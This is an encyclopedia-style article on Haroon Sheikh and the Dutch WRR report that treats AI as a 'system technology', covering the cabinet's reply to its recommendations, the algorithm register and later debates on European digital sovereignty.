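# Haroon Sheikh on AI as a system technology and Dutch AI policy

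## Haroon Sheikh and the idea of AI as a system technology

Haroon Sheikh is a Dutch philosopher who studies how governments deal with new technology. He is a senior research fellow at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions. He also holds an endowed chair in Strategic Governance of Global Technologies at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. He is listed first on *Mission AI*, the 2023 English edition of a report that the council wrote for the Dutch government. In it, the council groups artificial intelligence with the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer as a "system technology", its term for a rare kind of technology that changes a whole society in ways nobody can predict.

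Sheikh studied public administration, political science and philosophy in Leiden and Oxford, according to the WRR. He wrote his doctorate on the influence of ancient traditions on modern societies, with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk among his supervisors. He has researched emerging markets for the investment firms Cyrte and Dasym, and from 2015 to 2018 he ran Freedomlab, a think tank on new technology and shifts in global power. His other books include *The Rise of the East* and *Embedding Technopolis*. According to the VU Amsterdam page *prof. dr. Haroon Sheikh*, he began his column in the newspaper NRC Handelsblad in 2016, started working for the WRR in October 2018 and joined the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report in 2024.

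### The request and the authors

The Dutch state set up the WRR provisionally in 1972 and gave it a permanent legal basis in 1976. Its members are professors from different fields who take on questions that cut across ministries. The AI report began with a cabinet request, which the state secretary of economic affairs submitted on 11 June 2018, as the minister, Blok (2021), told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*. The cabinet wanted multidisciplinary research into how AI affects "public values", a broad term in Dutch policy that here covered equal treatment, freedom of choice, safety, health and sound decision-making. It also asked whether the government's existing instruments were adequate. Corien Prins, the council's chair, sent the finished report to Prime Minister Mark Rutte on 5 November 2021.

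*Opgave ai* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021) lists six people who prepared and wrote it. Two were council members, Prins, who had first responsibility, and Mark Bovens. Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers coordinated the project, and Eline de Jong and Monique Steijns worked on it as staff. The group spoke to more than 170 outside experts. Sheikh was not a member of the council, which issued the advice in the name of all its members. The English edition, *Mission AI* (Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, 2023), lists only three names, with Sheikh's first.

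That makes it hard to say how far "system technology" is his own idea. The council commissioned a background paper on AI as a general-purpose technology "in historical perspective" from Sjoerd Bakker and Pim Korsten, who worked at Freedomlab, which Sheikh had led until 2018. Prins and colleagues rely on that paper for several historical episodes, including Edison's public exhibitions of electric light and the Luddites' machine-breaking. This suggests that Sheikh had a hand in the historical approach, but it doesn't show that he coined the term.

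### What the term means

A system technology has three properties. People use it across the economy for all sorts of purposes. It keeps improving. It also makes complementary innovation possible, meaning that people in other fields invent new things with it, and those inventions make the original technology more useful. In the animation that accompanies the English edition, *Mission AI*, the WRR speaks of driving innovation "in combination with other technologies". Electricity had many uses, unlike a lawnmower or a toaster, which does one job and leaves little to discover. The electric iron did a good deal to get electricity into people's homes.

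The council uses a European Commission expert group's definition of AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals.

All three properties come from economics. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used them to define a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), and built a model around the third. In the model, a firm makes the general technology at some level of quality, and firms in many other sectors each decide how much to spend on their own applications of it. Complementarity means that an application is worth more when the underlying technology is better, and that improving the technology is worth more when there are more and better applications. Each party bears the full cost of its own research but collects only part of the benefit, so the makers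 and users all invest less than would be best for everybody, and the technology develops too slowly. This is an argument for some kind of coordination that doesn't depend on historical evidence.

The council accepts that AI meets economists' criteria for a general-purpose technology, but it prefers the term "system technology" for two reasons. Economists who write about general-purpose technologies mostly want to measure growth, while the council wanted to describe changes in how people live and how institutions work. Economists also disagree about which inventions qualify (one tally of the literature reached twenty-eight), and the council saw no need to settle that debate. It chose "system" to convey two ideas that "general purpose" leaves out. The first is that AI consists of, and depends on, a set of other technologies, such as data, chips and networks, much as electricity depends on generators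 and cables. The second is that AI affects society as a system, and people work out those effects through long adaptation and negotiation.

The new term keeps the same three criteria, so any technology that passes the economists' test also passes the council's. But it directs policymakers to look at courts, schools, professional standards and who holds power over whom, where an economist would look at output per hour. This makes the claim harder to refute. A long period of weak productivity growth would be evidence against calling AI an engine of growth, but hardly against a prediction of "systemic effects" over several decades.

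Other scholars were also looking for a different label at the time. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) moved from "general purpose technology" to "large technical system", a term historians of technology use for systems like power grids, in which machines, companies and rules develop together. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari, whom Prins and colleagues cite in a footnote, objects to singling out one invention. He prefers to speak of "development blocks", and his block for information technology contains semiconductors, computers, software and network equipment.

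### The argument from history

The council's case for treating AI in this way runs roughly as follows:

1. AI resembles the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer.
2. Nobody could say beforehand what those technologies would do to society.
3. Fitting them into society took decades, and the same kinds of work came up each time. (The council sorts this work into five tasks, from correcting false images of the technology to finding a position among other countries.)
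4. The state's role grew as each technology spread.
5. Therefore government should prepare for AI as a whole, and early, instead of dealing with one issue after another.

The council's comparison of AI with electricity is the strongest. Both are partly intangible and reach people as part of other products. Scientists pursued both out of curiosity long before anyone knew how to make money from them. The evidence for complementary innovation from AI was thin in 2021. The council acknowledged that AI was too new for this to be proven and relied instead on productivity forecasts from consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC.

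The computer is a more awkward problem. AI runs on computers, so it may be the latest stage of an old system technology rather than a new one. The WRR answers that AI has its own scientific history, with booms and slumps, and that it became a social phenomenon much later than the computer or the internet did. This shows that AI research is a separate field, but not that AI is a separate technology in the relevant sense, and on Nuvolari's view of blocks it probably isn't. The answer makes little difference to the policy advice, but it does affect the count of precedents, because the computer is the most recent of the four and its own embedding is unfinished.

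The comparison also has a selection problem, because the council picked four technologies known to have transformed society and looked for what they had in common. Genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which also came with great expectations, appear in the report mainly as lessons about public fear. A sample of successes can show what embedding looks like, but not how often a promising young technology gets that far.

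The most serious objection to the resemblance is that AI acts. Electricity does nothing until somebody connects it to a machine, which then does what its designer built it to do, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself. The council recognised this difference. It includes autonomy in its definition of AI and borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's notion of "third-order" technologies, which operate other technologies with no person in between. One of its examples is a speed camera that triggers a fine and has it posted to the car's owner. But in its conclusions, the WRR treats the "relative autonomy" of AI systems mainly as a difficulty in getting people and machines to work together effectively. That approach fits a doctor with a diagnostic tool much better than a system that can take a long series of actions which nobody reviews one by one, and none of the four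 precedents offers guidance on such a system.

### Effects that nobody could list

Several historical examples illustrate the claim about unpredictability. City dwellers welcomed the car as a clean machine because it would rid the streets of horse manure and the diseases that came with it. Railways and cars then changed the layout of cities, since people no longer had to live near their work. Household appliances affected the position of women. Prins and colleagues draw on these cases to address the cabinet's question of what AI does to public values. The natural way to answer is to go through a list of values such as privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. Many such lists already existed, and one count that the report cites found more than three hundred sets of ethical principles for AI.

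The council gives several reasons why a list of values is inadequate. AI is at an early stage, so any list is provisional. Different values matter where AI is used in different settings, such as health in a hospital or road safety in traffic. A technology can also change what a value means to people, as the car did with freedom and privacy. AI and society shape each other, whereas the word "impact" suggests a fixed society affected from outside. AI may also serve some values better than current practice does.

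This is a persuasive argument against trusting any list to be complete. Lists are still useful, though, and the authors agree, calling the existing inventories very important for the present debate. Some effects are also easier to see than others. Early motorists could not foresee the suburb, but after the first fatal accidents everybody knew that cars kill people. A government that prepares only for surprises might neglect harms that are already visible.

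There is also some tension between saying that history shows the effects of these technologies to be unforeseeable and using history to predict what is coming. The council resolves this by predicting only the kinds of work that will be needed, not their content. For example, somebody will have to write rules for AI, but nobody can yet say which rules. This is consistent, but it makes the forecast rather general.

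### Decades of adaptation

The electrification of American factories is probably the best-known case of slow embedding. The economic historian Paul David used it as a parallel in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and if a shaft stopped, every machine on it stopped. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings on a single floor, and shut down one part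 of the plant while the rest kept running.

In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories. Their share passed one half only in the early 1920s, some forty years after the first central power station opened, and manufacturing productivity jumped at the same time. David gives mostly practical reasons for the delay. Old factories still worked, so scrapping them made no sense; power was expensive at first; and architects, engineers and managers had to learn how to design a plant around the new motors. He also warns against taking the parallel between the dynamo and the computer too literally.

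The council mentions this history only in passing and does not cite David's article. Prins and colleagues note that factories had to reorganise to make room for electric cables and, citing more recent economists, that electricity took years to make the economy more productive on balance. The only explanation they single out for the delay is energy supply, with the example of early British steam engines that ran only near coal mines. David's account would have supported their argument better, because it shows that the technology worked but the organisation around it did not yet fit. Their own long example is the barcode. After the first scans in the mid-1970s, it took some thirty years for companies along the whole supply chain to change their processes to match.

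Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will mostly follow the same timetable. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the slow spread of those products through society. The spread depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, and they see no reason why better models should speed that up much, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it. They also discuss factory electrification, for the same purpose as the council would have.

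AI might, however, speed up its own development. AI systems can write software, and AI research consists largely of writing and testing software, so a better model could shorten the time needed to develop the next one. The dynamo offers no precedent for this, because dynamos were not used to design better dynamos. The computer is a partial precedent. Engineers have long used computers to design chips, but people still did the research and used the computers for drafting and checking.

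Even then Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about adoption, because they write about how fast hospitals, courts and factories change, and faster progress in AI models does not mean that nurses can be retrained faster. But the gap between the speed of AI progress and the speed of adoption matters for the council's argument. The factory owner of 1900 was adapting to a motor that would be much the same ten years later, whereas an organisation that spends five years fitting its work around an AI system may find that the system has long since been replaced. AI agents might also take over part of the adaptation, such as rewriting old software so that new tools can connect to it. Where that happens, David's forty years are a poor guide to how long adoption will take. The council had good reason to say that embedding takes effort and happens unevenly, but the number of decades is the least reliable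 part of the analogy.

### The growing role of the state

The WRR uses the car as its main example to support the claim that government's role grows. The council lists seat belts, insurance, number plates, airbags, driving tests, traffic rules and road signs, and points out that nobody could have foreseen the need for all of these when the first cars appeared. The rules arrived slowly in the Netherlands, which introduced a speed limit in towns in 1957 and on motorways only in 1974. Seat belts became compulsory in the front seats in 1975 and for the other passengers in 1992. Regular roadworthiness tests started in 1982. The council adds that these rules helped the car, because people trust a machine more when somebody inspects it.

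Concentrated power is the other recurring reason for the state to step in. General Electric and Westinghouse dominated American electricity, and three Detroit companies dominated cars. Rockefeller's Standard Oil grew so powerful that the American government broke it up.

It is less clear that this happened every time, and the computer, the technology on the list most similar to AI, is the weakest support for the pattern. With encryption, a branch of computing, the opposite happened. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption from the 1970s and gave up around 2000, after companies, researchers and civil-rights groups had fought the policy for years. The council also describes this episode, but as a lesson about international rivalry. For much of the internet's history, governments also chose to intervene little, which the council regards as a mistake.

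Even where the state's role did grow, starting early would not necessarily have been better. Britain regulated early with the Red Flag Acts of the nineteenth century, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every mechanical vehicle on the road. This kept the vehicles too slow to be of much use. The council knows this example, but it bases its case for early preparation on the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can still steer it but doesn't know where the harm will come from. Once the harm is plain, companies have built their business on the existing arrangement and have the power to defend it. The council's answer is to build up knowledge and institutions early, use flexible rules at first, and make them binding as experience accumulates.

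That answer depends on the early period lasting long enough for lawmakers to learn something. With the car, Dutch lawmakers had most of a century. If AI comes to speed up its own development, they may have far less time between the first signs of trouble and the point at which arrangements are hard to undo. That would strengthen the case for preparing early, because responding as slowly as governments did to earlier technologies would be too slow.

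## The five tasks for government and the Dutch cabinet's reply

The WRR divided the work of preparing for AI into five tasks. It made two recommendations for each, and a separate final one on how the ministries should organise themselves. The cabinet replied on 7 October 2022, eleven months after the WRR sent its report, with a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Kabinet, 2022), and an annex answering each recommendation.

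The six ministers and state secretaries who signed the letter agreed that AI is a system technology and that government has to guide its spread. In their summary of the council's report, they wrote that AI could contribute to economic growth of up to 1.4 per cent of GDP a year if people use it well in many fields. That figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which the ministers credit in a footnote, but its place in the summary makes it look like the council's finding.

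### Demystification and the algorithm register

Demystification means clarifying what people are talking about when they discuss AI, and replacing myths, whether doom scenarios or inflated hopes, with understanding. The council recommended that government make learning about AI an explicit goal of its own work and foster "AI wisdom" among the public, starting with algorithm registers.

The cabinet agreed with both. For civil servants, it pointed to a September 2021 digital strategy, courses at the government's IT academy, and small projects that ministries could expand once they worked. For the public, it listed an upcoming revision of the school curriculum, a national AI course, and a travelling programme of debates and exhibitions. It also promised 2 million euros a year from 2022 to 2026 for digital skills, so that everyone could think critically about AI.

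When a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, debated the reply on 25 January 2023, Van Weerdenburg of the right-wing opposition party PVV objected that the money was an existing budget for people who struggle with computers, relabelled as AI spending (*Verslag van een commissiedebat*, Tweede Kamer, 2023). Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, answered that basic skills were part of demystifying AI, though not enough by themselves. She said some four or five million people in the Netherlands could not take full part in the digital world. That is a good reason to spend the money, but learning to apply for a benefit online does not teach people much about AI.

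The cabinet made a more substantial promise to set up an algorithm register, a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use, so that citizens can see them and check how government works. In the cabinet's first outline, each entry would cover an algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use was proportionate. The cabinet promised to include at least the high-risk algorithms and eventually to require public bodies by law to register their algorithms.

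The register has existed since 2022, but there is still no legal duty to use it. In the January 2023 debate, Van Huffelen said that a duty could come in 2024 at the earliest. The government first had to decide which algorithms to cover and what information to ask for, and it wanted the duty to match the European AI Act, which was still under negotiation. In September 2025 a later state secretary, Van Marum, told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) that he did not "(yet)" consider a legal duty opportune. The register then held 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 at the start of that year. He preferred to develop the Algoritmekader, the government's guidance on responsible use of algorithms, into a set of norms that independent auditors could check. Three months later he said his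 ministry was encouraging publication in the register.

Public bodies' current obligations therefore rest mainly on political promises. The justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) describes two categories in the register's guidelines: high-risk AI systems (category A) and other "impactful" algorithms (category B). The ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for the algorithms that central government uses to select people or cases for checks, most of which are in category B.

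A body may, however, leave sensitive details or even a whole algorithm out of the register, because a fraudster who knows which indicators trigger a check can avoid them. It must be able to justify the omission, as the government explained in a paper to the Tweede Kamer in November 2025. Bouchallikh, an MP for the green party GroenLinks, had worried about such exceptions in the 2023 debate, because algorithms can do most damage to civil rights in law enforcement. Van Huffelen assured her that the public would still see that such an algorithm existed, and that the supervisor would always have access to it. The 2025 rule gives the public less, since it lets a body leave some algorithms out entirely.

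Government auditors have since examined the register's entries. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises two investigations by the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal audit service. The auditors read 37 entries from ten national organisations. The administrative fields were almost always in order. Under "considerations", however, the organisations listed almost only advantages, and they left the impact assessment field empty in two thirds of cases. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries. Half of the organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought from a supplier, and it was not always clear whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it.

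The other investigation, into the Algoritmekader, covered eight organisations, including the tax authority and the benefits agency UWV. Six had barely heard of it beforehand, and staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. This weakens Van Marum's argument, because the Algoritmekader was supposed to make a legal duty unnecessary for the time being. A legal duty would presumably produce more entries, but it wouldn't by itself produce better ones. The council wanted the register to help the public understand AI, and an entry that outsiders can't follow does little to help.

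### Contextualisation and the choice of an AI identity

Contextualisation concerns how AI will work in practice, outside the laboratory. The council started from the premise that a technology works only when people have fitted it into its surroundings, which differ from field to field. It recommended that the Netherlands choose an "AI identity", meaning the domains in which it wants to develop and use AI, and find out what changes to the technical environment those domains need. It also wanted a system of training and certification to improve the skills and critical judgement of people who work with AI systems.

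The cabinet declined to choose domains because AI affects so many fields. It preferred to fund knowledge that several sectors could use, on subjects such as data sharing, human-centred AI and the training of specialists. It wrote that AI was a means of reaching goals in different sectors, not a goal in itself. The Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of companies, universities, public bodies and civil-society groups, and the investment programme AiNed would develop these subjects with and for the sectors.

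There is a respectable economic argument for this. In the model by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described earlier, firms invest too little in research because much of the benefit goes to others. Knowledge useful in many sectors is a prime example, so it makes sense for the state to fund it. Choosing domains is also risky when a technology is moving fast. If the cabinet had picked its domains in October 2022, it would have done so weeks before ChatGPT was released.

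But in the same model the users also invest too little in their own applications, and general research doesn't solve that. Somebody has to sort out patient records before a hospital can do much with AI, and that work doesn't carry over to a port or a power grid. A country of modest size cannot do this work in every sector at once. Rajkowski, an MP for the governing liberal party VVD, came close to this argument in the debate when she said that the Netherlands would never match American or Chinese spending and should look for what it was good at, though her own answer was values and human-centred AI, which is not a domain. The cabinet's approach therefore seems better for research and the council's for the harder job of getting AI into use, and the cabinet could have combined them.

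The cabinet named energy, health care, mobility and logistics, and the technical industry as sectors that would "in any case" use the shared knowledge. This looks like the start of a choice, but the list is so broad that it rules out very little. The cabinet also kept the phrase "Dutch AI identity" and defined it as human-centred AI, which should be transparent, explainable and free of discrimination. Few governments would openly oppose that aim. In the debate, the minister of economic affairs, Micky Adriaansens, herself called "human-centred AI" yet another slogan before explaining what she meant by it.

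On training and certification, the cabinet agreed that the interaction between people and machines deserved attention, but referred mostly to the AI Act. Under the draft Act, an organisation using a high-risk system would have to assign its oversight to somebody with suitable competence, training and authority. The cabinet expected later technical standards to define "suitable". It did not commit to a certification system. Three months later, Adriaansens reported that the Dutch AI Coalition was working on a certificate for professionals who want to use AI at work or have to make decisions about it.

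### Engagement

Large companies and governments are usually the first to use a new technology, so this task concerns who else should have a say. The council recommended making civil-society organisations better able to deal with digital matters. Amnesty and digital-rights groups such as Bits of Freedom already understood AI well, but organisations that speak for workers, small businesses, patients, teachers or people in poverty were much less prepared.

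The cabinet largely overlooked this distinction in its reply. It mentioned online training modules for people who work in health care, education and the creative industry, and a forum in which schools' organisations share information. These may well be useful, but a nurse who takes a course is in a different position from a patients' association that can challenge a hospital's software. The closest match was a working group of the Social and Economic Council, an advisory body that includes unions and employers, which monitored the effects of digitalisation. The cabinet announced no money for the weaker groups that the Scientific Council for Government Policy had in mind.

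The council also asked for good feedback between the developers of an AI system, its users and the people it affects. Developers are often far removed from the users, and both are far removed from the citizen whose application a system has flagged. Yet users and citizens are well placed to spot mistakes. The council observed that organisations often stop evaluating a system after the trial period, and that some legal protections don't apply when a system processes no personal data.

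The cabinet supported this advice and gave concrete examples. A guideline tells public bodies to set up an evaluation cycle after they introduce an algorithm. The Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays out state pensions and child benefit, consults citizens' panels of around 250 people while it develops, runs and evaluates its algorithms. The cabinet also described duties under the draft AI Act. Developers must inform users, and users must report risks to developers, but these duties connect only two of the three parties. According to Rajkowski, the Netherlands had secured a complaints procedure in the European negotiations. This would give citizens their own way to raise problems, but only after harm had occurred.

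### Regulation

One of the tasks is to decide what legal frameworks are needed. The council thought that lawmakers were focusing too much on the technology itself, as in the AI Act, and too little on its wider effects, such as lost jobs or AI's electricity use. It recommended linking AI regulation to a debate about the whole digital environment and drawing up a broad legislative agenda. It also wanted the state to use legislation to steer developments in surveillance and data collection, the imbalance between public and private parties, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

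The cabinet said it shared the council's view of an active state. In the next paragraph, it wrote that making broad choices in advance about how to regulate was "not useful", because the right instrument depends on the context. It would keep a dialogue going instead. It also recalled telling parliament in November 2020 that the general legal framework was broadly ready for algorithms.

The point about context is fair, and the council itself had acknowledged that there is no standard approach to regulating AI. But the cabinet's reason doesn't really answer the proposal, because a legislative agenda doesn't have to decide which instruments to use. It can list subjects where the law may fall short, with somebody responsible for each. In the debate, for example, Bouchallikh raised energy use, and Adriaansens referred to a study of digitalisation and sustainability that she had already promised.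 A legislative agenda would have included the subject without an MP having to ask.

The cabinet responded much more positively to the points about surveillance and market power. It "fully" endorsed the observation that companies build much of the internet economy on collecting data, and that rules for particular kinds of data would not change this. It thought action would be most effective at EU level and listed forthcoming laws, including the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for dominant platforms, and the Data Act, which should make it easier to switch between cloud providers. Adriaansens later argued against Dutch rules stricter than the European ones, even to protect human rights, because they would damage the country's position in the long run. A national law would probably have little effect on such large companies anyway.

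The Dutch cabinet promised a supervisor for algorithms. A new directorate at the Dutch data protection authority began this work in January 2023 with a budget of 1 million euros, due to rise to 3.6 million in 2024.

### Positioning

The last task concerns the Netherlands' place in the world. The council wanted the country to think less in terms of a race between nations and to build an "AI diplomacy" aimed at cooperation, above all within the EU. It also advised the country to strengthen its defences against a growing "information war" and the export of what it called digital dictatorship.

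AI diplomacy was the easiest recommendation for the cabinet to accept, because the Netherlands was already doing a lot of it. The cabinet named trade missions, closer exchange of knowledge with the United States and Singapore, work on international standards, talks on an AI treaty in the Council of Europe, and a conference on military AI planned for 2023. In the debate, Rajkowski asked why the government didn't do more. Adriaansens went through a similar list, and Rajkowski said that halfway through she had thought "never mind". The cabinet conceded that a real strategy would need better coordination between domestic and foreign policy, and said it was still looking into this.

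On defence, the cabinet cited export controls on surveillance software and a new law for screening foreign investments, but on the information war it offered little beyond two threat assessments. One covers disinformation only when it accompanies a cyber incident, and the intelligence services help write the other. Both are written without political direction, so the cabinet was reluctant to promise anything about them.

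### The coordination centre

The council's closing recommendation was to build a "policy infrastructure" for AI, beginning with an AI coordination centre. According to Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023), in *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga*, the centre would give policy departments, supervisors and the agencies that carry out policy a fixed structure for meeting and learning from each other. It would pool their knowledge, give direction on questions that matter to government, and identify opportunities and risks. It could also help draw up the broader legislative agenda. The council wanted to anchor it politically in a ministerial sub-council for digitalisation, a committee of ministers that prepares decisions for the full cabinet.

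The cabinet created neither. It had just started a committee of senior officials from nearly all ministries, the Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering, to strengthen advice to the existing sub-councils. To support the committee, officials from all ministries would meet regularly about AI, collect signals from agencies and supervisors, and track relevant research. This covers much of the information work proposed for the centre, but the officials would have no organisation of their own and no group of ministers specifically responsible for AI.

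In the internal memo *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie'* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2022), officials told their minister that the cabinet had chosen not to set up a new sub-council when it took office. They also reported that the draft reply had included passages on an "AI-unit" to follow up the council's advice. The ministries could not agree on the unit's form or staffing, so the officials changed the text to provide for regular meetings instead. The reply to parliament did not mention this disagreement.

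In the debate, Adriaansens objected on principle to placing the work outside the ministries, because that would also move the responsibility away from them. She said the means should not be confused with the end, which was good coordination. The officials' committee, the AI Coalition with its roughly 500 members and the new directorate at the data protection authority would, in her view, provide that. Van Weerdenburg called the arrangement a patchwork. She wanted an independent centre, open to everybody, because parliament otherwise had to take the minister's word that the officials were coordinating well. Dekker-Abdulaziz of the governing party D66 also thought a link between government and the regional AI hubs was missing, and asked about an expertise centre.

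The minister's point about responsibility is a decent objection to Van Weerdenburg's independent centre. It is weaker against the council's proposal, because the sub-council would have kept ministers in charge. On 28 March 2023 Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga tabled their motion asking the government to adopt the council's recommendation, carry it out and report back to parliament soon.

Part of the same problem has since returned in another form. In July 2026 the government announced that a Dutch Digital Service would start work that summer. The DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid says the service will have its own technical staff, push priority projects forward, promote common standards and issue guidelines for modern software development. The cabinet will decide on the service's final mandate and funding in 2027. The service is meant to repair the government's fragmented IT and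 has no stated role in monitoring the risks of AI or preparing legislation.

### Sheikh's verdict

In May 2023 Sheikh, speaking for himself, said that the government had failed to embrace the recommendations and had moved too slowly. He was not a neutral judge, since he was one of the report's two coordinators. Van Weerdenburg had been harsher in January, calling the reply "window dressing". Rajkowski thought the cabinet deserved compliments, but she could imagine that the reply didn't go far enough now that AI was changing so fast.

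The cabinet defended itself with a long list of policies. Many of them, such as the national AI action plan and the AI Coalition, dated from 2019, two years before the council reported. These earlier policies cannot show that the government took the council's advice, though it may already have been doing some of what the council asked. Van Weerdenburg said that the council presumably knew about these policies and still considered its recommendations necessary. Adriaansens replied that the two processes had run side by side and that people had perhaps not connected them enough.

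Sheikh's first charge fits the coordination centre best, followed by the AI identity and the legislative agenda. In all three, the council asked for a choice or a new institution, but the cabinet offered cooperation and dialogue. The charge partly fits the advice on certification and on weaker civil-society groups, where the cabinet agreed with the aim but did little new. The second charge, slowness, fits the register, because the cabinet accepted that advice outright and four years later the legal duty still doesn't exist.

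His verdict is too harsh on AI diplomacy and feedback, where the cabinet could cite real activities. It is also hard to apply to surveillance and market power, because the Netherlands could press for European laws on them but could not control how quickly the EU adopted those laws.

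## Digital sovereignty and Dutch AI policy in 2025 and 2026

*Mission AI* was mainly about how a society takes up AI. Sheikh's later work under his own name examines who owns the machines, cables and software that AI runs on. In a June 2025 talk, *De geopolitiek van digitalisering*, he divided the relation between digital technology and society into three phases. The first was about economic opportunity and political freedom, and the second was about social drawbacks. The third is about digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or the EU to decide about its own digital infrastructure without depending on foreign companies or governments.

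He said a "Trump shock" had made the subject urgent. On one slide he quoted Vice President J.D. Vance, who told the Paris AI summit that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also quoted President Trump, who called EU fines on Apple, Alphabet and Meta a "form of taxation".

### The stack

Sheikh analyses these dependencies with a model he calls the stack, a word that software engineers use for programs that build on one another. It is the framework of his book for general readers, which the publisher Boom, on its page for *Atlas van de digitale wereld*, presents as a survey of how far the Netherlands and the EU have got with digital sovereignty. An ordinary map puts countries side by side. Sheikh speaks of a "vertical world order", in which a country can be strong at one level and dependent at the next. From the bottom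 up, he distinguishes seven layers:

1. Raw materials are the metals and minerals that go into chips, cables and batteries.
2. Chips do the calculating and store the data.
3. Networks carry data between places, through cables, masts and satellites.
4. The cloud consists of data centres whose owners rent out computing power and storage.
5. Intelligence covers the AI models, such as the language model behind a chatbot.
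6. Applications are the programs people work with, from email to tax software.
7. Connected devices are phones, laptops, cars, cameras and other equipment with an internet connection.

The Dutch tax authority, customs and the benefits service have decided to move to Microsoft 365, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland*, a note for the cabinet that took office in 2026. The research organisation TNO found a steep rise in the government's use of generative AI, much of it running on American models. A tax official could plausibly ask an American chatbot to summarise a taxpayer's letter of objection, for example.

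The official types the question on a laptop that probably has an American operating system, using a chat window in Microsoft's office software. Dutch networks carry the question to a data centre that Microsoft runs, which may well be in the Netherlands. There a language model from an American company writes the summary. The chips are most likely an American design, made in a Taiwanese factory with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Chinese refineries processed some of the metals in them. The tax authority therefore depends on American companies for the top three layers and the cloud, and on several countries for chips and raw materials, while only the network is largely under Dutch control.

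This exposes the tax authority to two risks. The first is that American authorities can use FISA and the CLOUD Act to demand data about people outside the United States. The CLOUD Act applies to the company that controls the data, so keeping the data in a Dutch data centre offers little protection. The second risk is that the service stops. According to the Rathenau Instituut, the United States threatened in 2025 to cut off the International Criminal Court in The Hague from Microsoft, after which the court felt obliged to change supplier.

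Replacing a single layer may achieve very little. If the official used a French language model on Microsoft's cloud, both risks would remain. Moving to a European cloud as well would remove most of the risk, even though the chips would still be American. A cloud company can shut out a customer within hours, but installed chips keep working, and an export ban hurts their owner only when it needs new ones. An open AI model, which anybody can download and run, also keeps working once downloaded. The Dutch government has told parliament that such models are coming close to the most advanced ones. Sheikh's seven-layer diagram doesn't show how quickly a cutoff would take effect at each layer, but a public body should probably use that to decide what to replace first.

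A European supplier may be bought by a company from outside Europe. When the American company Kyndryl set out to buy the Dutch cloud company Solvinity, people feared that the American government could gain access to Dutch data or that the service could be blocked.

### EuroStack and its three tools

Sheikh says Europe imports about 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure, which he calls a bad picture but not a hopeless one. The figure shows that the tax official's situation is normal, but Sheikh's slide gives no unit (it could refer to spending, equipment or use), and an average over all layers is little help in judging where a cut-off would do damage.

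He discusses a response called EuroStack, a proposal to build up European technology in all layers together. It began among researchers and has grown into a broad project. The three tools he lists are public procurement, a European Sovereign Technology Fund, and "high impact digital services".

The tools fit together if the problem is seen as one of coordination, similar to the one Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described for general-purpose technologies. A European cloud company won't invest heavily without customers, and customers stay away until its service is about as good as Microsoft's. Procurement could supply the first customers, and the fund could supply capital. Widely used services would give the lower layers enough traffic to pay for themselves. The trade magazine Computable, cited by the Rathenau Instituut, reported that the tax authority went ahead with Microsoft because no European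 alternative was available. That may have been a sensible decision for one organisation, but if every public body decides the same way, no alternative will appear.

### Objections to the plan

Sheikh discusses three objections. The first, which he puts in quotation marks, is that legislation prevents innovation. He regards the other two, political unity and the cost to the treasury, as serious limitations and lists them separately.

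Sheikh had explained his view of regulation two years earlier. In *The West will have to run to keep up*, de Jong (2023) asked him whether Europe could compete with China without giving up values such as privacy. Sheikh said that innovation and protecting values were "perfectly compatible". He thought Europe's problem was the scale of its ambitions, along with a lack of strategy, planning and capital. He agreed that people were using privacy as an excuse. He also thought it naive to suppose that only Europeans worry about ethics, or that the state directs all innovation in China and the market directs all of it in the United States.

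In August 2025 the Dutch government (2025) gave parliament a set of figures against which to test this:

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | $19 billion (including the UK) |
| Estimated share of world computing power | 74% | 14% | 4–5% (EU only) |
| Share of AI patents | 14% | 70% | 3% |

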